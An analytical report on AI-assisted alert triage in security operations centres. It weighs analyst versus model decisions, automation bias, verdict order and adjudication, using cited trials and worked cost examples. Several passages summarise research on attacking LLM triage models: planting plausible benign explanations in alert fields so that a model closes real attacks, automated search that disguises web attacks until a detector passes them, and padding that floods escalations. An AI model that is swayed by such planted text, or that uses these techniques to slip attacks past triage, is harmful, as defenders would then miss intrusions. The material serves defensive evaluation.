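The main difficulty is that analysts lack the time to investigate every alert. SANS, a security training organisation, calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and states that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a similar figure, 55%, from a survey by Dropzone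 AI, which sells automated investigation and so benefits from such findings.

If the rule is that the analyst decides, an alert that nobody opens is closed by default. Suppose the analyst in the running example had time for only half the alerts, picked at random. The SOC would miss 20 attacks among the alerts the analyst read and all 100 among the rest. The model, which checks every alert, would miss 20 in total, with the same 990 false escalations.

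Leehealey replies that analysts spend much of their effort gathering the context of an alert, and that software can do this while analysts still make the decision. This helps, but even at one minute per alert, the company in the SANS example would need more than nine analysts who did nothing else, which is close to the upper end of the typical team size.

Accountability is also less useful if analysts approve closures without reading them, because a name on the record then shows whom to blame but doesn't make the closure more likely to be correct. A SOC can instead make a named person responsible for the rule a model uses to close alerts. CrowdStrike, which sells a triage agent called Charlotte AI, says that its customers' security teams set the criteria for escalating or closing alerts the agent has assessed. The person who approves those criteria can answer for thousands of closures, but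 only if they know how often the closures are wrong.

### The case for letting the model close alerts

A July 2026 opinion article in The Hacker News argues for automatic closure by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Most alerts raise simple questions, such as whether a file is known to be malicious or whether a login fits a person's habits. Analysts who answer hundreds of these a day slow down and start skipping the alerts that look least urgent. The article argues that software should investigate every alert, close the obvious noise, and leave people the roughly 2% that need judgement. It estimates that a company with 450,000 alerts a year has 54 real threats among the alerts that look like noise and that analysts never get to.

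These figures come from a vendor, Intezer, and are based on more than 25 million alerts. According to an earlier article in The Hacker News (2026), Intezer's product triaged those alerts with 98% accuracy. Intezer advertises the same division of work, sending less than 2% of incidents to a person. If the 98% applies to all alerts, the company with 450,000 a year would get 9,000 wrong verdicts. The product could therefore catch or miss all 54 hidden threats with hardly any effect on its accuracy.

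CrowdStrike claims that Charlotte AI agrees with the analysts of its own managed security service more than 98% of the time, and presents this as proof of accuracy. But the company worked closely with that service to develop Charlotte AI, and trained it on millions of real triage decisions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model imitating the service's analysts, including their mistakes.

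Some evidence from sources other than marketing supports this. *CORTEX* cites AACT, a 2025 system that learned from analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically, and reports that AACT reduced the workload with a low rate of missed attacks.

Consistency is another argument for the model. Two analysts may treat the same alert differently, or one analyst may treat it differently at the end of a night shift. In one of Canale's tests, a language model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts when he ran it twice. But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes, and an attacker can exploit that. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, used an automated search to disguise attacks on websites until a model called Clef let them through. The search succeeded with 26% of attacks within 150 queries, and those attacks continued to get through because Clef's answers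 didn't vary.

The more general danger is an attack of a kind the model has never seen. Kisielewicz and colleagues studied this by removing one family of web attacks at a time from all the data they used to train and adjust the detectors. One family was path traversal, in which the attacker asks a web server for files outside the folder it is meant to serve. Across ten training runs with that family removed, ModernBERT, a small language model, gave between 37% and 60% of path traversal attacks less than a 5% chance of being malicious. When it was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, it escalated only 50% to 81% of the attacks, compared with nearly all of them when its training had included that family.

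Two newer commercial models, Clef and Jev, did much better. The researchers used them without further training, and both escalated at least 97.6% of every family under the same limit. But their developers haven't disclosed the training data, so the models may have seen these well-known attacks before. An error rate that a SOC measures on familiar attacks is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust "benign" on an unfamiliar one.

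Canale's results show that a high closure rate can be misleading. When he sent every alert to a language model, it removed about 90% of the false positives but left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, depending on the model. The weaker of two Google models closed 31 of 59 alerts that showed an attack. Its "benign" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.57, which means it cut the odds of an attack by less than half. The stronger model closed 21 of the 59, for a ratio of about 0.40. The model in the running example has a ratio of 0.105, so its "benign" verdict is a much better reason to close an alert.

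Attackers can also write some of the evidence a model reads. Canale had an automated attacker add text to fields such as program names and command lines, and try again after each failure. Direct instructions to classify an alert as benign rarely worked, but plausible explanations did, such as a program name suggesting that engineers had authorised a debugging session. Within eight attempts, the attacker got the weaker model to close the alerts for 56% of the attacks that the model had not already closed without the added text.

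Supporters of automatic closure can answer that the SOC should decide in advance which alerts the model may close. Canale tested a pipeline that sent severe or high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it reported at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the stronger model lost none of the other 25 while cutting false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But it lost four attacks in three further periods. The pipeline also detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for, so limiting the model's authority helps only with attacks that the detectors find.

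### The case for letting either side escalate

The third position starts from the fact that wrongly closing an alert can do more harm than wrongly keeping it open, because a closed attack may never get a second look. Tsegai and colleagues therefore restricted when the component that makes the final decision in their triage system can call an alert a false positive. It must either have evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or show that the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. Under a rule like this, an alert can't be closed just because an analyst or a model didn't see a problem.

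An attack gets through only if both the analyst and the model miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so the rule misses four of the 200 attacks in the running example. Likewise, the chance that both correctly clear a harmless alert is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the SOC escalates the other 14.5% of harmless alerts.

The objection to the rule is the extra work it creates. Compared with letting the model decide, it catches 16 more attacks but sends 1,881 more harmless alerts to experienced staff, and the benefit disappears quickly if the extra work makes them less careful. The SOC would pass them 196 attacks instead of 180. If they recognised all 180 in the smaller queue, they would have to recognise about 92% of the 196 in the larger one to match that. An attacker could also create the extra work deliberately. When Kisielewicz and colleagues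 added meaningless padding to harmless web requests, Clef escalated 97% of them.

A SOC can respond by applying the rule only where a missed attack would be very expensive. A false closure costs far more on a server that controls every employee's login than on a visitor's laptop. If the cost ratio is 200 for the server and 10 for the laptop, for example, either the analyst or the model should be able to escalate an alert about the server, but both should have to agree before the SOC escalates one about the laptop. A quick third review can also lower the cost of escalation.

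Requiring the analyst and the model to agree makes more sense for drastic actions than for further investigation. Disconnecting a machine that people need may be far more disruptive than investigating it, so the SOC should require a higher probability that the alert is malicious before doing so. Even this rule would not be very safe in the running example, where 99 of the 243 alerts that both label malicious are harmless.

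### Two simulations with opposite results

Two simulations from 2026 compare human review with automatic action and reach seemingly contradictory results. In one, more human review makes the SOC catch fewer attacks, while in the other, human review catches almost twice as many attacks as automatic action.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled three automatic detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Attacks make up 2% of events. Analysts review a random share *r* of what the detectors flag. They confirm 90% of the attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events. The SOC acts automatically on every flagged event that the analysts don't review. The final rates are

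detection = 0.984 × (0.90*r* + 1 − *r*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*)

As the share under review rose from 12% to 100%, detection fell from 0.971 to 0.885 and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.126 to 0.007.

Detection had to fall under these assumptions, because the simulation counts any attack the detectors flag as caught if no analyst reviews it. Analysts can therefore only cancel detections. With no review, the simulation follows the "model decides" rule, and with full review it follows the rule that both must agree. In the running example, switching from the first rule to the second reduces the attacks caught from 180 to 144.

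Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not optimal, but this is true only if detection is all that matters. Per 100,000 events, raising review from 12% to 100% would lead to 172 more missed attacks and about 11,700 fewer false alarms. Ignoring the cost of analysts' time, full review is therefore cheaper unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a false alarm. They also recommend looking for an optimal level of review between the two extremes. Their two formulas don't produce one because both are linear in *r*, so if each type of error has a fixed cost, no level in between can beat the better of the two extremes. They acknowledge that an automatic response can fail, which would strengthen the case for review, and that analysts would do better to start with the most suspicious alerts than to pick at random.

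Canale's simulation covered 73 attacks over two days, and the detectors found 39 of them. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that depended on working hours. Under the second, the software isolated a machine or account at once if the language model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model classified as benign and passed the rest to a person.

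| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to containment | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic containment | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. A stricter version that required 95% confidence took 14 actions a day, and an average of 1.3 of them were wrong.

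The difference in time is hard to interpret because each median covers a different set of attacks. The attacks the model recognised with high confidence may also have been easier for a person to handle quickly. Canale gives the human reviewers a delay but mentions no error rate for them, which probably makes the first policy look better than it is. Attacks were also unusually common in this simulation, where 65 of the 114 alerts after the warm-up period were real. A person reviewing 76 alerts a day in an ordinary SOC would find far fewer attacks.

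The two studies reach opposite results mainly because they make different assumptions about who errs. In the first, human reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the attacks they see, while automatic action always succeeds. In the second, the automatic policy misses attacks because the model wrongly closes their alerts. Neither study used error rates measured from analysts and a model working on the same alerts, which a SOC would need to choose between the policies.

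### Showing analysts the threshold

A SOC can leave the decision to the analyst and still use the cost calculation by displaying the threshold next to the model's verdict. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose a display that shows a calibrated probability of attack, a label for how uncertain the model is, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert based on the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so the display recommends escalation when the probability is above 1/11, or 9.1%. Without the recommendation, an analyst who sees "15% likely to be an attack" might close the alert because 15% sounds low, even though it is above the threshold.

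The study compared three conditions on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, using two ordinary classifiers. In the baseline, the simulated analyst escalates when the model's probability is at least 50%. In the "misaligned" condition, the analyst sees an uncalibrated probability and escalates only when it is at least 70%. In the "aligned" condition, the analyst follows the recommendation.

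| Classifier and condition | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

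The aligned condition cut the cost by 83% with one classifier and 93% with the other. Even the misaligned condition had a slightly lower cost than the baseline with the random forest, because it avoided more than 4,000 false alarms and missed only 109 more attacks.

The experiment changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The third part of the design, the uncertainty label, made no difference to the decisions. Under a safety rule, the analyst escalates any alert with high uncertainty, which Chowdhury and Tanvir define as a probability between 45% and 55%. But the display already recommends escalating everything above 9.1%. The rule could change a decision only if the threshold were above 45%, which would require a missed attack to be less than about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

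A SOC that copied this display would also have to recalibrate the probabilities for its own base rate. Suppose a model trained on data in which half the records were attacks gives an alert a 50% chance of being an attack. The evidence in that alert has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its true chance is still the running example's base rate of 1%. The display would recommend escalating the alert even though 1% is far below the threshold. With correct probabilities and the same ten-to-one costs, it would recommend closing both kinds of disputed alert in the running example, since their chances of being attacks are 3.9% and 0.84%.

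The comparison used only simulated analysts, who obeyed each condition's rule exactly. A real analyst might ignore a recommendation to escalate an alert with a 10% chance of attack, especially after many false alarms. To test this, Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would each judge the same alerts under all three conditions.

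## What happens to an analyst's judgement when the model's verdict is shown first

The calculations so far treat the analyst's verdict and the model's as separate pieces of evidence, but analysts often see the model's verdict as soon as they open an alert. People's judgements tend to shift towards the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. People also tend to check a machine's verdict less than they should, which is called automation bias. Either effect can lead analysts to repeat a model's mistake that they would have caught on their own.

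SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than hallucination, where a model invents facts. One wanted developers to tune the models to err towards false positives. These are opinions, though, and few researchers have measured how much seeing a model's verdict changes security analysts' decisions.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

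Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, provides the most direct evidence. He tested a Microsoft AI agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but he recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and randomly divided them into three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the emails that the agent had called malicious, then the rest, each with the agent's verdict and a short justification. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, and didn't know that an agent had arranged the queue.

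The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono added mistakes for the analysts to catch by reversing its verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails. He gave each a justification that suited the false verdict. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, he used the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

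Each analyst classified 25 emails. The agent had the right verdict on four attacks and 19 harmless emails, and a planted wrong verdict on one attack and one harmless email. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. He paid analysts who worked in good faith between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

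| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Verdict shown | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Flagged the attack | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Benign, correct | Cleared the harmless email | 86% | 65% | 21 points (p = 0.009) |
| Malicious, wrong | Flagged the harmless email | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Benign, wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |

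When the agent called an attack benign, analysts who saw that verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack as analysts who worked alone. Seeing the verdict made no significant difference when the agent called a harmless email malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's verdict without scrutiny when it calls an email malicious.

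The counts behind the asymmetry are small, because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. The 46% is about 26 people out of 56, and the 17% is about nine out of 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a false benign verdict is 12 to 46 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 29 points. For a false malicious verdict, the interval is −13 to 25 points, so analysts may also defer to malicious verdicts to an extent the trial was too small to detect.

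Bono's headline results are more favourable to the agent. Bono reports that analysts who used it found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and had a 77% higher F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the analyst flags). Both results describe a policy that Bono calls "resolve-benign", under which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts see only the others. Microsoft's product already works this way, but nobody in the trial worked under this policy. Bono therefore calculated the results by combining the aware group's answers on the emails the agent had classified as malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

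Bono also assumed that the agent made no mistakes, just as it had made none on the original 93 emails. An analyst would then open 11 emails instead of 93, and precision would rise from 42% to 100% only because no harmless emails would reach the queue to be wrongly flagged. He estimates that removing the emails the agent judged benign accounts for 83% of the productivity gain, and that seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations accounts for the other 17%.

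The gains shrink but remain large if the agent makes as many mistakes as Bono planted. Analysts then find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute when a fifth of the emails are malicious, and F1 rises by 48%. Recall falls from 79% to 70%, but adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the drop to four points, which is not significant. Under these conditions recall can't exceed 80%, because the agent closes one attack in five before anyone reads it.

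### Whether to review what the agent calls benign

Bono concludes that SOCs should let the agent close the emails it considers benign. He argues that analysts who see a benign verdict usually agree with it, so having them review those emails takes a lot of time and catches little.

The control group's results suggest that a SOC could hide the agent's verdict from reviewers instead of abolishing the review. Analysts who didn't know the verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, far more than analysts who had already read "not malicious". The next table compares these policies by applying the trial's percentages to 100 queues like those in the trial, with 500 attacks and 2,000 harmless emails. The last row assumes that analysts would treat the emails the agent had cleared as the control group did.

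| Policy | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 89 | 713 |
| Analysts review everything and see every verdict | 94 | 320 |
| Agent closes what it calls benign, analysts review the rest | 148 | 54 |
| Analysts review everything but see only malicious verdicts | 65 | 719 |

When analysts saw every verdict, they missed about as many attacks as when they worked alone, but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. They missed more attacks when the agent was wrong and caught about as many more elsewhere. Hiding the benign verdicts would help analysts catch 29 more attacks than showing them, but would also lead to 399 more false alarms.

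The best policy again depends on how bad a false closure is compared with a false escalation. Ignoring the analysts' time, closing the emails judged benign unread is best if a false closure is less than about five times as bad. Between five and 14 times, analysts should review every email with the verdicts visible, and above 14 they should review the emails judged benign with the verdicts hidden. These thresholds apply when one benign verdict in 20 is wrong. If only one in 200 were wrong, they would be about 52 and 144. Bono's advice therefore suits a SOC with a very accurate agent or one where mistakes do little harm, but the analysts' behaviour alone doesn't justify it.

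Some of the deference was also sensible. Under the trial's scoring, flagging an email was worthwhile if it had more than a 20% chance of being an attack. The aware group knew that an email with a benign verdict had about a 5% chance, so an analyst in that group needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by almost five before flagging it. Analysts missed more attacks partly because they followed the incentives. A SOC that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm would have to tell its analysts so.

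The 83% probably overstates what independent review would catch in practice. Bono planted the errors on emails the agent had classified correctly, and a real agent is more likely to fail on emails that would also mislead people. The justifications could bias the result in the other direction, since generic text borrowed from another email may be less persuasive than what an agent writes for its own mistake.

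The order of the emails also complicates the results. In the aware group, the attack with the false benign verdict always appeared in a run of 20 otherwise harmless emails, and analysts may become less alert during such a run even if they see no verdict. The blind group had the same order, so its results could separate the effect of the run from the effect of the verdict, but Bono's comparison of answers to the planted errors leaves that group out. The trial also covered only phishing, where the analyst can read the whole email. An alert about network traffic usually requires more searching, which could make analysts more dependent on the model.

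In the running example, four of the 20 attacks that the model misses get through when either the analyst or the model can escalate and the analyst works independently. If the analyst sees the model's verdict first and misses 46% of the 20, as in the trial, about nine get through. But the analyst would also raise fewer false alarms. In the trial, seeing a correct benign verdict reduced the share of harmless emails wrongly flagged from 35% to 14%. The same proportional drop would cut the harmless alerts that only the analyst flags from 1,881 to about 750. Hiding the verdict would catch about five more attacks but add roughly 1,130 false escalations, or about 217 for each extra attack caught. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the rates for phishing emails apply to other alerts.

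### What a second verdict adds

The previous section multiplied the analyst's and the model's likelihood ratios, which is valid only if their errors are independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) examines what happens when their evidence overlaps. It represents each side's evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, *ℓ*_H for the human and *ℓ*_A for the AI. The person decides according to the sign of

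*w*_H *ℓ*_H + *w*_A *ℓ*_A

where the weights describe how much each source counts. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so with both weights at 1 this is the calculation from the previous section for a case where the two classes are equally likely to begin with. If the human and the AI have both relied on the same log entry, adding their evidence at full weight counts that entry twice. People who overlook this commit what economists call correlation neglect.

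Suppose the analyst in the running example repeats every benign verdict from the model. A SOC that treated the two verdicts as independent would calculate a 0.024% chance of attack for an alert that both call benign. The true chance would be 0.11%, more than four times as high, because the analyst's verdict would add no information.

In the Microsoft trial, seeing the agent's verdict influenced analysts' judgement without determining it. Among emails that the agent called benign, a "benign" verdict from an unaided analyst had a likelihood ratio of 0.17/0.65, or 0.26, so it cut the odds of an attack by about three-quarters. From an analyst who had seen the agent's verdict, the ratio was 0.46/0.86, or 0.53, which cut the odds by only about half. A "malicious" verdict multiplied the odds by 2.4 if the analyst was unaided and by 3.9 if the analyst had seen the agent's verdict. Analysts who contradict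 a verdict they have seen tend to have better reasons, so a SOC should give their objections more weight than those of unaided analysts, and their agreement less.

The university's analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign drafts after reading them. Banstola and colleagues had told them to treat the output as decision support, not as an authority, but the analysts' agreement is still weaker evidence than independent verdicts would have been.

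Even when the model's verdict is hidden, the analyst's and the model's errors may still be correlated, since both may rely on the same incomplete logs. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* recommends training the AI to supply what the human lacks, which reduces the overlap, and separately teaching people how far to trust it. A SOC might therefore prefer a model that catches the attacks its analysts tend to miss over a slightly more accurate one that fails on the same alerts they do.

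### When explanations help

A model that explains its verdict gives the analyst something to check, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2025), Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four kinds of explanation in simulated alert triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

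| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have changed the model's verdict. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Participants could also move sliders to try other values. Using these took longer and was more tiring, but it made participants test the model's logic. They read the written rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them without question, and novices in particular trusted them too much.

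The difference between the two best kinds was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions (24 people, with four alerts for each kind). Rajhans also had no group without explanations and didn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. Higher accuracy could therefore mean that people followed good advice more often, without being better at rejecting bad advice.

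A much larger experiment in medicine does make that separation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, the bare prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and the written explanation by 13.4. When it was wrong, the prediction lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and the explanation by 21.1.

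The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. By these figures, adding the explanation gives better overall accuracy than showing the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation counts all errors equally. In a SOC, the AI's rare wrong verdicts include the missed attacks, and a persuasive explanation does the most damage there.

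### Whether expertise protects analysts

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no training in the task and little reason to care about it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think this explains much of the disagreement among studies. Nine of the studies they reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them to judge such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

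The pattern is plausible, since people with a stake in the outcome have more reason to check. But it rests on 13 studies that differ in many other ways, and the Microsoft trial doesn't fit it well. Its participants were professionals doing a common SOC task for performance-based pay, and a false benign verdict still raised their miss rate by 29 points.

Medical experiments also give mixed results. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, but their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

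*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Despite their training and freedom to ignore the AI, these doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

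Time pressure may make analysts rely even more on the model's verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and another with AI advice. Their final estimates depended slightly more on their own first judgement than on the AI's recommendation, but the recommendation had more influence when they had less time. An analyst with hundreds of alerts in the queue works under similar pressure.

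Evidence from SOCs that could settle the matter is still scarce. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Chowdhury and Tanvir's planned test of their alert display would also help, but they have postponed it because of limited resources and ethics review restrictions.

### Recording the analyst's verdict first

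A SOC can protect an analyst's judgement by asking for their verdict before showing them the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the diagnoses in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second.

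On the findings with the clearest answers, the radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately were more accurate than those who judged first when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made very little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags.

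Radiologists who had already committed to a diagnosis revised it in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, even though the AI alone was more accurate than they were. If a SOC records the analyst's verdict first and then lets the same analyst make the final decision, the model may have almost no influence. The SOC can avoid this by applying a decision rule to the two recorded verdicts or by passing disputed alerts to someone else.

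Seeing the AI's verdict first can also improve decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were higher than the 75% they got without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. One would expect this when the AI is better than the person, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

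The trial also showed that the model can anchor on the person's answer. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's instructions called for an independent analysis. Even so, in a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48%, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. A SOC that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the analyst's notes out of the model's input as well as the model's verdict off the analyst's screen.

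Asking analysts to judge an alert before they see the model's verdict may take more time, but how much is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues found that both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a significant difference. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant. Even a small delay per alert adds up in a SOC with thousands of alerts a day.

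The order should therefore depend on what the SOC wants from the analyst. Showing the model's verdict first makes sense when the model is clearly more accurate and the analyst's main job is to act quickly on its warnings. Recording the analyst's verdict first makes sense when the analyst is there to catch attacks the model has missed, or when the SOC wants to use the analyst's verdict as an independent training label. The model can still save the analyst time by collecting logs and identifying the machine's owner, as long as the SOC hides the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded one.

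If a SOC showed malicious verdicts and hid only the benign ones, as the Microsoft results might seem to support, analysts would soon work out that an alert without a verdict was one the model had labelled benign. The order of the queue could also reveal this. To prevent it, the SOC would also have to hide a random share of the malicious verdicts and mix those alerts in with the ones labelled benign.

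## Sending disputed alerts to a further review

A SOC that has recorded the analyst's and the model's verdicts independently can settle a disagreement with a fixed rule or by adjudication, which is a further review of the disputed alert. Adjudication takes longer than applying a rule, but the reviewer can look for evidence that neither the analyst nor the model had, for example by phoning the machine's owner.

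### Setting up the review

The workload depends on which differences count as disputes. For the university's 108 tickets, an analyst team would have seven to review if only outright conflicts counted, and 48 if every ticket without two matching, definite verdicts did. Both numbers would probably have been higher if the analysts hadn't read the agent's draft first.

A senior analyst usually makes the best reviewer, but senior analysts also handle escalated alerts, so each review takes time away from investigating possible attacks. A second analyst of the same rank as the first is easier to spare but has probably had the same training and may make the same mistakes.

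Another model is a cheaper option than either, as long as it doesn't just continue the first model's reasoning. In two of the five simpler set-ups that Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH, the language model reviewed its own investigation with its earlier reasoning still in its context. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly without finding any new records. In the other, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. A third set-up ran the whole investigation three times and took the majority verdict, but it missed 54% of the attack alerts, compared with 40% for the simplest set-up.

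The reviewer needs the alert, the records each side found, and the searches that produced them, including those that returned nothing. The SOC should withhold both verdicts, and who gave them, until the reviewer has recorded their own. Otherwise the reviewer may side with a respected colleague or be swayed by the model's answer. A reviewer who sees only disputed alerts will know that either the analyst or the model called each one malicious, so the SOC should mix in some undisputed ones.

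It still matters who gave which verdict. In the running example, an alert that only the model flags is more likely to be an attack than one that only the analyst flags. The SOC can account for this without telling the reviewer who flagged the alert, by combining all three verdicts afterwards using their likelihood ratios.

Some reviewers will remain uncertain, so the SOC needs a time limit and a default decision. The default can be to escalate the alert, with a note of what evidence is missing, if the remaining chance of an attack is above the cost threshold for escalation.

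### What a review achieves in the running example

Suppose the SOC escalates the 243 alerts that the analyst and the model both label malicious, closes the 16,933 that both label benign, and sends the 2,824 they disagree on to a reviewer. A perfect reviewer would catch all 52 attacks among the disputed alerts and clear the 2,772 harmless ones. Four missed attacks and 99 false escalations would remain, because the reviewer never sees alerts that both the analyst and the model got wrong.

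A more realistic reviewer makes as many mistakes as the analyst, missing 20% of attacks and wrongly flagging 10% of harmless alerts. If these errors are independent of both the analyst's and the model's, the reviewer misses about 10 of the 52 attacks and flags 277 harmless alerts. The SOC then misses about 14 attacks in total and makes 376 false escalations, the same result as a majority vote of three.

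Independence is a strong assumption for two colleagues who read the same logs. Suppose the reviewer repeats the first analyst's verdict on half the disputed alerts, picked at random, and judges the other half independently. The SOC would then miss 27 attacks and make 1,178 false escalations, more of each than if it let the model decide without review.

The next table gives the total harm, measured in false escalations, when a false closure is 10, 50 or 200 times as harmful as one false escalation. It leaves out the reviewer's time.

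| Reviewer | Attacks missed | False escalations | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 | Cost at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 | 99 | 139 | 299 | 899 |
| Like the analyst, independent | 14 | 376 | 520 | 1,096 | 3,256 |
| Copies the analyst half the time | 27 | 1,178 | 1,450 | 2,538 | 6,618 |
| None, best of the four earlier rules | varies | varies | 659 | 1,990 | 3,671 |

At a cost ratio of 50, the independent reviewer saves the equivalent of 894 false escalations compared with the best rule without a review. That is about a third of a false escalation for each of the 2,824 reviews. If a false escalation costs $200, a review is worth having only if it costs less than about $63.

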